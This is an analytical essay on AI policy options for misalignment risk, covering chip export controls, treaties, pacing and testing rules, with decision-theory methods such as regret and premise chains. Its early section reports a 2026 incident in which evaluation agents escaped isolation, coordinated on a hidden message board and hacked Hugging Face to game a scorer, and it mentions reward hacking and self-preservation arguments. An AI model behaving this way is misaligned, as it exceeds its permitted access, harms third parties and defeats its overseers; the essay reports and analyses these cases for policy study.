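# Comparing AI policy options for reducing misalignment risk: export controls, treaties, pacing and domestic measures

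## The policy options and the risk they are meant to reduce

Misalignment risk is the risk that a highly capable AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and causes a catastrophe, such as permanent loss of human control. Because governments cannot legislate an AI system's aims, policy options work by changing the conditions under which companies build such systems. The main options are export controls on who may buy the hardware, diplomacy with rival countries, binding treaties, deliberate slowing of development, and domestic rules on transparency and testing. People who take misalignment equally seriously disagree about how much these options help, and about whether export controls help at all or make things worse.

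### Misalignment and loss of control

Developers shape an AI model's aims indirectly through training, largely by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure. The measure rarely captures exactly what they want, so a model can learn to score well in ways its developers would have forbidden. Researchers call this failure reward hacking. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an old example, in which a program in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over and never finished the race.

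Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system, but the worry is about systems that can plan over long periods, write software and deceive the people supervising them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) collects the main arguments. Ajeya Cotra claimed in 2022 that the most straightforward way of building advanced AI probably leads to loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that misaligned systems would tend to acquire self-preservation as an intermediate goal, because a system cannot achieve its other goals once it is switched off.

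The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that misalignment makes it more likely but is not its only cause. AI can also do great harm without being misaligned. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), separates misalignment from misuse, mistakes and structural risks. The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters most for policy, because a measure that keeps a powerful model away from a hostile army addresses misuse but may do nothing about a model that its own developers cannot control.

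An incident in July 2026 made the concern more concrete. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models, using agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI had configured the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two researchers from the testing organisation METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that roughly 1,200 agents were on the unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how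 the automated scorer worked so that they could pass anyway. The agents often acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they went ahead with it.

OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and traced part of it to training. Attempts at elaborate cheating had become more frequent during one of the training runs behind the main model involved, and training had then reinforced this behavior. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several signs, including an alert on June 27.

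None of this amounts to catastrophe. The agents were pursuing a benchmark score, they got in one another's way, and OpenAI began shutting down the test runs eleven days after the message board behind the attack appeared. The case is relevant because it combines three things: capable systems pursued an aim that nobody had given them, collected credentials and access because these were useful for almost anything, and got past the controls around them. Experts dispute how far one can extrapolate from this case to permanent loss of control.

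### Why policy so often starts with chips

Compute is the processing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. It appeals to regulators because it is the easiest input to AI to control. Chips are physical objects that have to be manufactured, shipped, housed and supplied with electricity. Ideas are harder to contain because they spread through papers and employees who change jobs, and code and trained models are files that a thief can copy.

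The supply chain is also narrow. A few firms, led by Nvidia, design the chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced ones. The most advanced factories depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A government with authority over two or three of these companies, or with influence over the governments that have it, can affect global supply.

The chips end up in data centres that are hard to hide. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the nonprofit AI Futures Project, Nick Marsh notes that data centres are for now large and run hot. He thinks US intelligence agencies could find a high proportion of the world's compute without any other country's cooperation, and that existing law probably lets the federal government compile a detailed account of the chips inside the United States. Tracking the chips gets harder with delay,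 because the total stock grows and China makes more of its own.

Controlling compute is a blunt way to reduce misalignment risk. A chip count gives a rough idea of how much training someone could do, but no information about the aims of the resulting model. Any policy that works through compute can affect misalignment only indirectly, by changing who trains large models and when.

### Five levers

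Export controls include chip controls, which restrict the sale or rental of advanced AI chips to named countries, above all China, and equipment controls, which restrict the machines used to make them. The US Commerce Department issues both, but much of the equipment would still reach the restricted countries unless the Netherlands and Japan, home to other major suppliers, imposed similar controls. Chip controls affect how much compute Chinese developers can get now, while equipment controls affect China's capacity to make its own chips later. Marsh therefore judges the two separately, and finds equipment controls somewhat more promising.

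Heads of government and their ministries conduct diplomacy, though academics and former officials sometimes open unofficial channels. Diplomacy places no limits on AI by itself, but it affects what each government believes about the other's intentions, and therefore whether a later agreement is possible. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the United States and China were weighing official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge.

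Binding treaties require states to take part, and a treaty on frontier AI would achieve little without both the United States and China. It would govern model training in every country that joined, and it would depend on verification, the technical and institutional means of checking that each party complies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of such a treaty, which would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until developers can build it safely. Its drafters acknowledge that the agreement would give up the US technological lead, risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think racing is worse.

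Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, without stopping all development. A company can do it alone, a government can require it, and two governments can agree on it, so a treaty is one way to achieve pacing. In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked governments in an open letter to "pace" frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find empirical evidence of rapid progress towards AI that does AI research without human help, one of the concerns surrounding the letter. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also said it would use pacing when its safeguards fall behind.

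Legislatures and regulators set domestic transparency and testing rules, which apply only to developers within their jurisdiction. Transparency rules give outsiders more information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties for noncompliance. A testing rule can go further if a bad result keeps a model off the market. *Mapping AI Policy*, a legal primer, distinguishes rules that prevent harm from rules that respond to it, and notes that prevention is worth more where the harm is hard to reverse. Permanent loss of control is the extreme case of such harm. But lawmakers must predict a harm to prevent it, and incident reports are one way they learn which harms to expect.

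### What the levers were for

Few of these policy options were first designed to reduce misalignment risk. Governments use diplomacy and treaties for many purposes. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address catastrophic risks as a group, including attacks that people carry out with AI's help. Export controls had the original purpose least related to misalignment.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department cited human rights abuses and military concerns, chiefly China's development of advanced weapons. Transformer places the rules within a wider strategy of containing China, with chips as the chokepoint. It also reports that some concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do, lay behind the policy. Jason Matheny, whom it connects with the controls, had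 researched existential risk at Oxford. But it describes officials as fearing that China would reach AGI first and gain irreversible dominance, which is a different risk from misalignment, where neither government would control the technology.

The article is a polemic against the idea of an AI race, which may bias its account of motives, but later events fit that account. Under President Trump, the argument over chip sales centered on market share and influence. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Misalignment was no more a part of that case for loosening the controls than it had been of the public case for imposing them.

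Any effect of chip controls on misalignment risk is therefore a by-product, and evidence that the controls achieve their original purpose does not show that they reduce this risk. If the controls deprive Chinese weapons laboratories of computing power, the 2022 policy has done much of what its designers wanted. For misalignment risk to fall as well, three more conditions would have to hold, and each needs its own evidence. The controls would have to hold back China's most advanced AI developers and so lengthen the US lead, the time by which the United States is ahead. American companies or the US government would have to use the extra time to make AI safe rather than to go faster. And the gain would have to outweigh any harm the controls do to the prospects of an agreement with China.

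### Plans A to D

Whether those steps hold depends on the situation in which AGI arrives. Marsh sets out the AI Futures Project's four categories of situation. Their labels refer both to strategies and to the worlds that result from them.

| Plan | Who steers | Where time for safety work comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A: international agreement | Governments, chiefly those of the United States and China | The parties slow down together and verify that nobody trains models beyond the agreed limits |
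| B: US government-led lead | The US government, without a strong international agreement | The United States builds a lead of at least a year, partly by sabotaging uncooperative projects such as Chinese ones, then spends it on safety research that AI systems carry out |
| C: cautious leading company | One or more companies with some concern about misalignment; little government involvement | The companies gather as much compute and power as they can and hope to spend the resulting lead on safety later |
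| D: unrestrained company race | Private companies, the leader among them unconcerned | Almost nowhere; a handful of employees work on the risks |

Marsh considers Plan A by far the best option but the least likely, and C or D the most likely. Marsh writes that catastrophe, whether through AI or a human seizure of power, is "at least half as likely" under Plan A as under Plan B, which in context has to mean half as likely or less. Marsh presents this as a judgement, based mainly on Plan B having no obvious exit. The United States could impose its will on the rest of the world, or hand control to AI systems that may be misaligned, and China could see either coming and escalate. The two countries could still make a deal, but later, with more at stake and years of Chinese chip production to account for. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a long worked example of Plan A, in which the US and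 Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it.

The same policy can have different effects in these four scenarios. Plan B depends on a lead over China, so chip controls that deny China compute help it. Plan A depends on a reliable count of the world's chips and on China's willingness to make a deal, and controls that encourage smuggling make the chips harder to count. Pacing helps under Plan A, which is itself a slowdown that binds both countries, but under Plan D a company that slows down alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead. Marsh raises a similar problem with strong data centre security, which keeps rivals from stealing models but also hides a developer's progress from anyone who might have raised the alarm.

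A government choosing a policy in 2026 does not know which of these worlds it will face, and its choice affects which one comes about. For example, a policy that would improve the outcome of a race can also make racing more attractive, and so lower the odds of an agreement that would have been better still.

People with nearly the same goals disagree about export controls. Some advocates of a worldwide ban on superintelligence, to last until someone can prove it safe, see almost no downside to chip controls in the meantime. They argue that the controls slow AI development abroad and reduce competitive pressure, and that chipmakers are the only powerful opponents, since both safety advocates and people who want faster AI progress support them. They dismiss as overly clever the objection that controls will push China into building a stronger chip industry. Marsh, who also wants an international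 agreement above all, leaves export controls out of the post's firm recommendations because he is "very uncertain if they are good or bad", and adds that opinions within the AI Futures Project vary.

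## How to judge a policy's robustness and its potential for harm

Marsh is unsure whether export controls help or harm. This is called sign uncertainty, and it is distinct from uncertainty about the size of a policy's effect. Someone can be confident that a policy has a large effect on misalignment risk and still not know whether to support it. Suppose one policy would lower the probability of catastrophe by between one and five percentage points, while another might lower it by eight points or raise it by four. More research on the first would help a government decide how much to spend, but the government does not yet know whether to pursue the second policy or its opposite.

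### Robustness and downside risk

Downside risk is the chance that a policy makes the outcome worse than having no policy, multiplied by how much worse. A policy with a 20% chance of raising the risk of catastrophe by eight percentage points has a downside risk of 1.6 points (0.2 × 8). A policy with an 80% chance of raising it by two points has the same downside risk but is much more likely to do harm.

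Robustness is the degree to which a policy still reduces risk when its premises or the surrounding conditions change. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed the idea for long-range planning in a 2003 report for RAND, a US research organisation. The report concerns "deep uncertainty", in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the main forces relate to one another, how likely different possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. All three problems apply to misalignment policy. The report calls a strategy robust if it performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, judged by the values of the different parties.

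Effectiveness is separate from robustness. It is how far a policy lowers risk when its premises hold, so a treaty could be highly effective but fail as soon as one party found a way to cheat. Feasibility is whether a government can enact the policy and carry it out. Popularity is how many people support the policy and how powerful they are. The broad support for chip controls is a reason to think Congress might tighten them, but it is not evidence about whether they raise or lower risk.

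### Policies as chains of premises

A premise is a claim that must be true for a policy to reduce risk by the route its supporters describe. To write a policy as a chain, an analyst starts from what the government actually does and asks, at each step, what has to happen next for the risk to fall. Take a rule that bars developers from using or releasing a new model until it passes a safety test. It needs at least four premises:

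1. The tests detect dangerous aims, even in a model that recognises a test.
2. Developers submit every model that matters, including those they keep for internal use.
3. The regulator holds back a model that fails, despite commercial and military pressure.
4. No less careful developer elsewhere fills the gap.

If four premises are independent and each has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Someone who gives each premise those odds should therefore think that at least one is probably false. Supporters of a policy tend to overlook this because each premise sounds plausible as they explain it.

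The 24% figure can mislead because premises are rarely independent. A government worried enough to pay for good tests is also more likely to hold back a model that fails them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government takes the danger seriously, and that each premise has a 95% chance of holding if it does and a 45% chance if it does not. Each premise still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all four hold rises to 43%. One premise can also make another less likely, as when strict enforcement gives developers more reason to hide models or move abroad. Depending on how four premises at 70% each are related, the chance that all four hold can be anywhere from zero to 70%. The solution is to estimate each premise's probability assuming the earlier ones are true, and then multiply.

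A policy may also work by more than one route. Even if the regulator never blocks a model, other developers might learn from the test results that a training method is dangerous. If this second route has a 30% chance of working, independently of the first, the chance that at least one works is 47%.

The biggest omission is what happens when a premise fails. Suppose the testing rule lowers the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points if every premise holds and has no effect otherwise. With a 24% chance of success, it lowers risk by 1.2 points on average. But if failure raises risk by two points, the rule raises risk by about 0.3 points on average. The harm depends on which premise fails. If developers submit few models, the rule does little either way, but if the tests miss dangerous aims, a pass may reassure people about a model they would otherwise have watched closely.

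Critics can abuse premise chains too. Ten independent premises that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all being true, so a critic can make almost any policy look hopeless by splitting the case for it into enough premises. The claim that a policy will backfire also depends on a chain of premises, so anyone who multiplies probabilities in the case for a policy should also do so in the case against it. For example, a testing rule would drive dangerous development abroad only if developers can move, another country has the chips and electricity they need, and they are less careful there.

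### Expected change in risk

The usual way to combine such estimates is to list the scenarios, estimate what the policy does in each, and weight by probability:

Expected change in risk = Σₛ pₛ × Δₛ

Here pₛ is the probability of scenario s, and Δₛ is the risk of catastrophe in that scenario with the policy minus the risk without it. A negative total means the policy lowers the risk on average. Downside risk is the same sum over only the scenarios where Δₛ is positive.

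In this form, the formula assumes that the policy does not change the probabilities of the scenarios, but many AI policies do. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the United States and China reach an agreement and 30% if they race, and that the chance of an agreement is 30%. The overall risk is then 24%. If a policy lowers the risk in a race from 30% to 27% and the chance of an agreement stays the same, the overall risk falls to 21.9%. If the policy also cuts the chance of an agreement to 20%, the overall risk is 23.6%, and most of the gain is lost. If the chance of an agreement falls below about 18%, the policy does net harm, even though it makes a race safer. These numbers are invented, but the same tradeoff is at issue in disputes over any measure that improves the outcome of a race and makes a race more likely.

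The more general method is to calculate the total risk using the scenario probabilities with the policy, calculate it again using the probabilities without the policy, and take the difference.

### Regret

Expected value depends on probabilities, and under deep uncertainty nobody agrees on those. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book first published in 1954, discusses a rule that does without them. For each scenario, take the result of the best available policy and subtract the result of the policy in question:

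Regret(a, s) = best available result in s − result of a in s

Savage preferred to call this quantity "loss", because he found "regret" too emotional and because the decision-maker may never learn how large it was. Under the minimax regret rule, the decision-maker finds each policy's largest regret across the scenarios, then chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

Each entry in the table below gives the percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe, with the regret in brackets. A minus sign means the policy raises the risk. All the numbers, including the probabilities, are invented.

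| | Scenario 1 (50%) | Scenario 2 (30%) | Scenario 3 (20%) | Expected reduction | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 10 (0) | 4 (0) | −8 (10) | 4.6 | 10 |
| Policy Y | 4 (6) | 3 (1) | 2 (0) | 3.3 | 6 |
| No policy | 0 (10) | 0 (4) | 0 (2) | 0 | 10 |

Policy X has the highest expected value because it does so well in the most likely scenario. Policy Y is best on minimax regret because it falls at most six points short of the best choice in any scenario, while X can fall ten points short. Having no policy gives the lowest expected value, and its largest regret is at least as large as X's.

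A government that applied minimax regret mechanically would make some strange decisions, because the rule ignores probability and so gives a far-fetched scenario as much weight as a likely one. Savage's example is an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Almost anyone would have bet against it, but the best choice under the minimax rule was to toss a coin to choose a side. Opponents of a policy can therefore weaken the case for it by inventing a scenario, however unlikely, in which it does terribly.

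Adding a policy that is not itself chosen can also change which policy wins. Suppose a reckless policy Z would reduce risk by 18 points in scenario 1 but raise it by 5 points in scenario 2 and by 20 in scenario 3. Z has the largest regret of all, so it is not chosen. But it raises the best available result in scenario 1 to 18, which increases Y's largest regret to 14 while X's stays at 10. X now beats Y, although neither policy has changed. Savage compares this to a customer who is about to buy a chicken, learns that the butcher also has geese, and asks for a duck. Analysts therefore have to settle which AI policies count as available before calculating any regret. If the list includes an airtight global treaty, every modest measure will have large regrets in the scenarios where the treaty would have worked, even if no government could have obtained it.

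Savage treated the minimax rule as a rule of thumb, not as a way to identify the best act. He thought it most acceptable when the largest regret under the recommended choice is small compared with what one could lose under the alternatives. In the table, these figures are six points and ten points, so the case for Y is weak by that standard. In the preface to the 1972 edition, he went further and listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics of his time.

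The RAND researchers knew of these faults and kept the regret measure but dropped the strict rule. They looked for strategies with small regret across many futures and several value systems, then reported the futures in which the chosen strategy did badly. Their test case was sustainable development. They generated many scenarios with a computer model, rejected a series of candidate strategies, and settled on one that set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted policy every year, with a limit on costs. It performed well in most of the futures under four value systems. They then asked colleagues to think up surprises and tested the strategy against those too.

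An analyst can do the main part of this without a computer, by searching for plausible futures in which a favoured policy fails. If the analysis also uses probabilities, the RAND researchers advise asking how different they would have to be to change the conclusion. In the table, if scenarios 1 and 2 keep their relative odds, Y overtakes X on expected value once scenario 3's probability exceeds about 29%. The choice between X and Y therefore depends on whether scenario 3 is more or less likely than that, which is a much narrower question than whether X is a good policy.

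### Cluelessness and crucial considerations

Sometimes the evidence does not settle even the narrower dispute. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about consequences. In the first, which Greaves calls simple cluelessness and considers harmless, the unknown possibilities cancel out. For example, helping an old lady across the road could, through some unlikely chain of events, lead to the birth of a future dictator, but so could not helping her, and there is no reason to think either more likely.

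Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are real reasons to think that one option has systematically better long-run effects, real reasons to think that the other does, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, but this also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both for and against a larger population. She says that large government decisions, such as whether to go to war, have the same structure. Export controls clearly do too, since there are specific reasons to think they could both give safety research more time and make an agreement less likely, and nothing guarantees that these effects cancel out.

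One model that Greaves explores replaces a single probability with a range. For someone who thinks scenario 3 in the table has a probability somewhere between 10% and 50%, one policy comes out better at 10% and the other at 50%. Depending on the decision rule, both policies are then permissible, neither is, or there is no fact of the matter. Greaves finds the last of these the most promising account of why such choices feel so uncomfortable, but she leaves open whether the discomfort deserves much weight, since people live with similar choices about jobs and children without being paralyzed. Policy Y still beats having no policy at every set of probabilities, because it does better in all three scenarios, so a person who is clueless between X and Y still has a reason to do something.

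The range can be wrong if it leaves out an argument that nobody has thought of yet. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Nick Bostrom (2014) calls an argument a crucial consideration if considering it would overturn the conclusion we would otherwise reach. His example is a hiker who has been carefully fine-tuning a route by compass and then notices that the compass's magnet has come loose.

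Several of these can apply to the same decision, each reversing the last. Bostrom's example is whether to fund nanotechnology. It would bring benefits, which is a reason to fund it, but it could also be used in weapons. If responsible people hold back for that reason, irresponsible ones will build it, which favours funding again. However, if the responsible people are already ahead, extra money only shortens the time to prepare. Then again, serious preparation may not begin until a large project is under way, in which case starting early gives more time. Bostrom continues for several more steps and sees no reason to think that the last one he reached is final. Most of these steps also appear in arguments about an AI race.

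Bostrom suggests deciding whether the world should want more or less of a few broad quantities before asking how to change them. His best guesses in 2014 were that slower progress in computer hardware would be good, and that the first team to develop advanced AI should have a lead of many years so that it could slow down at the end. He found it very hard to tell whether faster economic growth would be good or bad. Even if he is right about a quantity, a policy that moves it in the right direction can still be harmful overall because it will affect other things too, as when a policy lengthens a lead but wrecks a negotiation.

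He advises avoiding hasty, irreversible actions and funding more analysis. He also advises changing one's estimates less than a striking new argument seems to warrant, because another may follow.

### Reversibility and opportunity cost

Simple arithmetic supports the advice about hasty acts. Suppose a policy has an even chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by six points and an even chance of raising it by four. If the government can never undo the policy, the expected reduction is one point. If the government will learn within a year whether the policy lowers or raises the risk, and can repeal it in time to limit any increase to one point, the expected reduction is 2.5 points. The extra 1.5 points are option value, the value of being able to choose again after learning more.

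Repealing a law does not necessarily undo its effects. A government can lift an export restriction in a day, but factories that another country built in response will keep running. A policy's option value depends on whether its consequences are reversible and whether it closes off later choices for others. If a measure leads a rival government to conclude that no deal is possible, neither side may be able to restore that option.

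Waiting has option value only if governments learn something useful before the harm occurs. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that when harm comes quickly, as in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a remedy applied afterward may come too late. With misalignment, governments could adjust as they learned if incidents accumulated slowly, but a sudden loss of control might be the first clear evidence that they had waited too long.

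The RAND paper favours adaptive strategies, which set out in advance how policy will change in response to new information. It uses the term "signposts" for the observations that should trigger a change. For an AI policy, these might include a measured change in the gap between American and Chinese models, or a rival government's refusal to hold talks. But the paper warns that decision-makers can pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices. It also notes that flexibility is not always an advantage. In the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver who visibly cannot swerve may win. Similarly, a government that keeps every option open may be less able to extract concessions than one that has committed itself to one course.

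Opportunity cost is what a government gives up by choosing one policy over another. Money is often the smallest part of it, because expert staff, senior officials' attention and concessions to offer a rival are all scarce. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for verifying AI agreements. A programme that hired ten of them for other work would remove a fifth of the field's workforce, however small the programme's budget. Regret captures this loss only if the list of options includes the alternative uses of these resources, and comparing a policy only with having no policy misses it.

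### Five criteria for low-regret measures

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, published five criteria for choosing AI policies under this kind of uncertainty. The paper was about the automation of AI research and was prompted by the July open letter on pacing. The institute was unsure how large the risks were, but it feared that governments that prepared nothing would later act in haste under public pressure, for instance by banning new data centres. It therefore looked for measures that would have few drawbacks if the risks proved low. It listed 23 that it said met all five criteria, including tighter chip controls and equipment controls.

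The institute wants measures to target only those AI development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harms. This assumes someone can identify those activities beforehand. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a cybersecurity evaluation, which many people would have considered safety work. The institute acknowledges that regulators would need carefully researched thresholds to distinguish dangerous research from other research, and such thresholds do not exist yet.

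Measures should also slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and preferably speed it up. This criterion assumes that the spread can be separated from the race to build more advanced AI, which is difficult in practice because the same chips can serve customers or train new models, and revenue from customers pays for research. The criterion must also mean spread within the United States and friendly countries, since chip controls exist to limit what other countries can do with AI.

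Another requirement is that a measure have only small downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. This criterion is the closest to the ordinary meaning of "low-regret", but it has the largest gap, because it doesn't cover the case in which the danger is large and the measure makes it worse. For example, one of the 23 recommendations is to ensure enough electricity for American AI leadership. More electricity would be useful if AI research never became automated, but if it did, and proved dangerous, the same power stations could speed it up. A measure can therefore pass this test and still lead to high regret in the scenarios that matter most for misalignment.

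The institute would avoid measures that systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. To apply this criterion, a government has to know who is cautious and expect them to stay that way. It can at least compare companies' published safety practices. Chip controls on China meet the criterion only if the United States would be more careful with a lead than China would, which is one of the main points in dispute.

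Finally, governments should not set up a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. This criterion covers only new apparatus, but the 23 measures would expand the role of export control officials and intelligence agencies, which already exist and which a future government could also misuse. A country without a suitable regulator may also end up improvising one in an emergency, which is the outcome the criterion is meant to prevent.

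These are sensible filters against wasteful or heavy-handed policy, and most of the 23 measures are probably easier to defend than the alternatives considered. But the filters do not resolve uncertainty about whether a policy helps or harms. The Institute for Progress put chip controls on its list, while Marsh, who also sought early measures that would hold up under uncertainty, left them out of his firm recommendations.

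### Inaction as a policy

Doing nothing also carries risk, because it leaves the pace of development and the choice of safeguards to companies that are racing each other. Analysts miss this risk if they measure harm against a baseline of no policy, since doing nothing then has a downside risk of zero by definition. Almost any policy large enough to affect misalignment risk could conceivably increase it, so a cautious government using this baseline will always be drawn to inaction. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) observe in *Shaping the Future* that people facing uncertainty often do nothing or take steps that worsen the long-term outlook.

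The objection is right about any rule that rejects a policy because it might do harm. Savage illustrates the problem with a man who suspects that his ladder is defective. A new one would cost him a little, a fall would hurt him a lot, and he decides to make the worst possible outcome as mild as he can. He will throw the ladder away however many tests show that it is sound, because no test can completely rule out a fall. A government that vetoed every policy with a conceivable downside would likewise ignore any evidence that the harm was unlikely.

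Using regret addresses part of the objection, because it compares every option, including inaction, with the best one available. In the table above, having no policy has a regret of ten points in the most likely scenario. Downside risk is still worth reporting alongside the expected change in risk and the largest regret, but it should not rule out an option on its own.

Someone who favours waiting can reply that a government can usually act later but may not be able to undo a measure. This is often true, and it is a good reason to prefer reversible measures. The argument is weaker where delay closes off choices, as it does with counting the world's chips.

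What counts as inaction can also be unclear. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, so leaving the rules alone now means keeping controls. Removing them would be the new intervention, which would rest on its own premises and could also backfire. Someone who is unsure whether chip controls help or harm therefore cannot avoid the question by recommending that the government do nothing. They have to compare specific alternatives, such as tightening the rules, keeping them as they are or trading them away in a negotiation.

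## Do export controls lengthen the US lead?

Export controls lengthen the US lead only if they reduce the compute that Chinese developers can use and this reduction puts Chinese models further behind American ones. There is good evidence that the controls have cut China's compute, although chips have leaked past them at every stage. The effect on models is harder to judge, because nobody can observe how far behind China would be without the controls.

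### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, sets performance thresholds for chips, and exporters need a licence to send chips above them to restricted destinations. The first rules, in October 2022, covered chips at least as powerful as Nvidia's A100, which dated from 2020. Nvidia then designed chips for China that fell just short of the limit. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, BIS tightened the rules a year later to cover those chips and extended them to companies operating overseas but headquartered in China. Both sets of rules also covered chipmaking equipment. In December 2024 the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies AI chips with data.

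The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had made for China, but it dropped that restriction in July. In May it announced it would not enforce a Biden rule requiring licences worldwide. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

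The administration approved exports of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but far fewer have arrived. Beijing was pressing the same companies to buy Chinese chips. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, and Nvidia has stopped shipping the chip to China.

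Until November 2026, the controls governed where chips went but not who used them remotely. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in a Malaysian data centre. BIS closed most of this gap with a rule released on November 16. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022. Data centres that share workloads count together towards this limit, according to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026). Chips already installed abroad can also need a licence if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies.

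Some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission from BIS, which will decide case by case. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them to China. But the rule exempts computing power for content recommendation systems, and Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). A week later, BIS blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation for diverting chips to China. In December, Congress may use the annual defence bill to require chips to verify their location.

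### How chips get past the controls

Refusing an export licence lowers China's compute only if the buyer has no other way to get or use the chip. Smugglers typically buy servers through a company in a third country and ship them on to China. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* describes an indictment in which a US export officer checking a company's servers at a Southeast Asian warehouse saw dummies with stickers peeled off the real ones.

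*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute at the time, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates. The first starts from public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them for false or overstated claims, and scales up for undetected smuggling, giving a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, giving a median of about 700,000.

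The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes a share between 10% and 80%, and its central guess of 25% relies on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two alleged schemes, one involving the server maker Supermicro and the other Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the computing power in its list of diversion cases, so the total would drop a lot if either allegation were wrong. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk fall within the same range, but they are not fully independent of Epoch AI's. ChinaTalk built on the center's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the center's method. Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only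 $0.6 billion of exports.

Renting chips overseas was simpler because it was legal. The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that overseas rentals supplied 24% of China's compute. Before the new rule, it forecast that they would grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, nearly a third of the total. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the current share at about a fifth, after an April estimate of more than a third. But it estimates that rentals make up a third of the compute useful for training the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese developers had used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for six leading models. The developers could only have obtained those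 chips by renting or smuggling them.

The institute's smuggling figures are hard to reconcile. Mint reports the institute's estimate that smuggled chips made up 22% of China's compute in 2026, while The Business Times reports its forecast of 7% by the end of 2027. The rental figures imply that China's total compute would roughly double in between, so even if smuggling stopped, the smuggled chips already in the country would still make up about 11%. The two percentages therefore probably measure different things, and neither should carry much weight alone.

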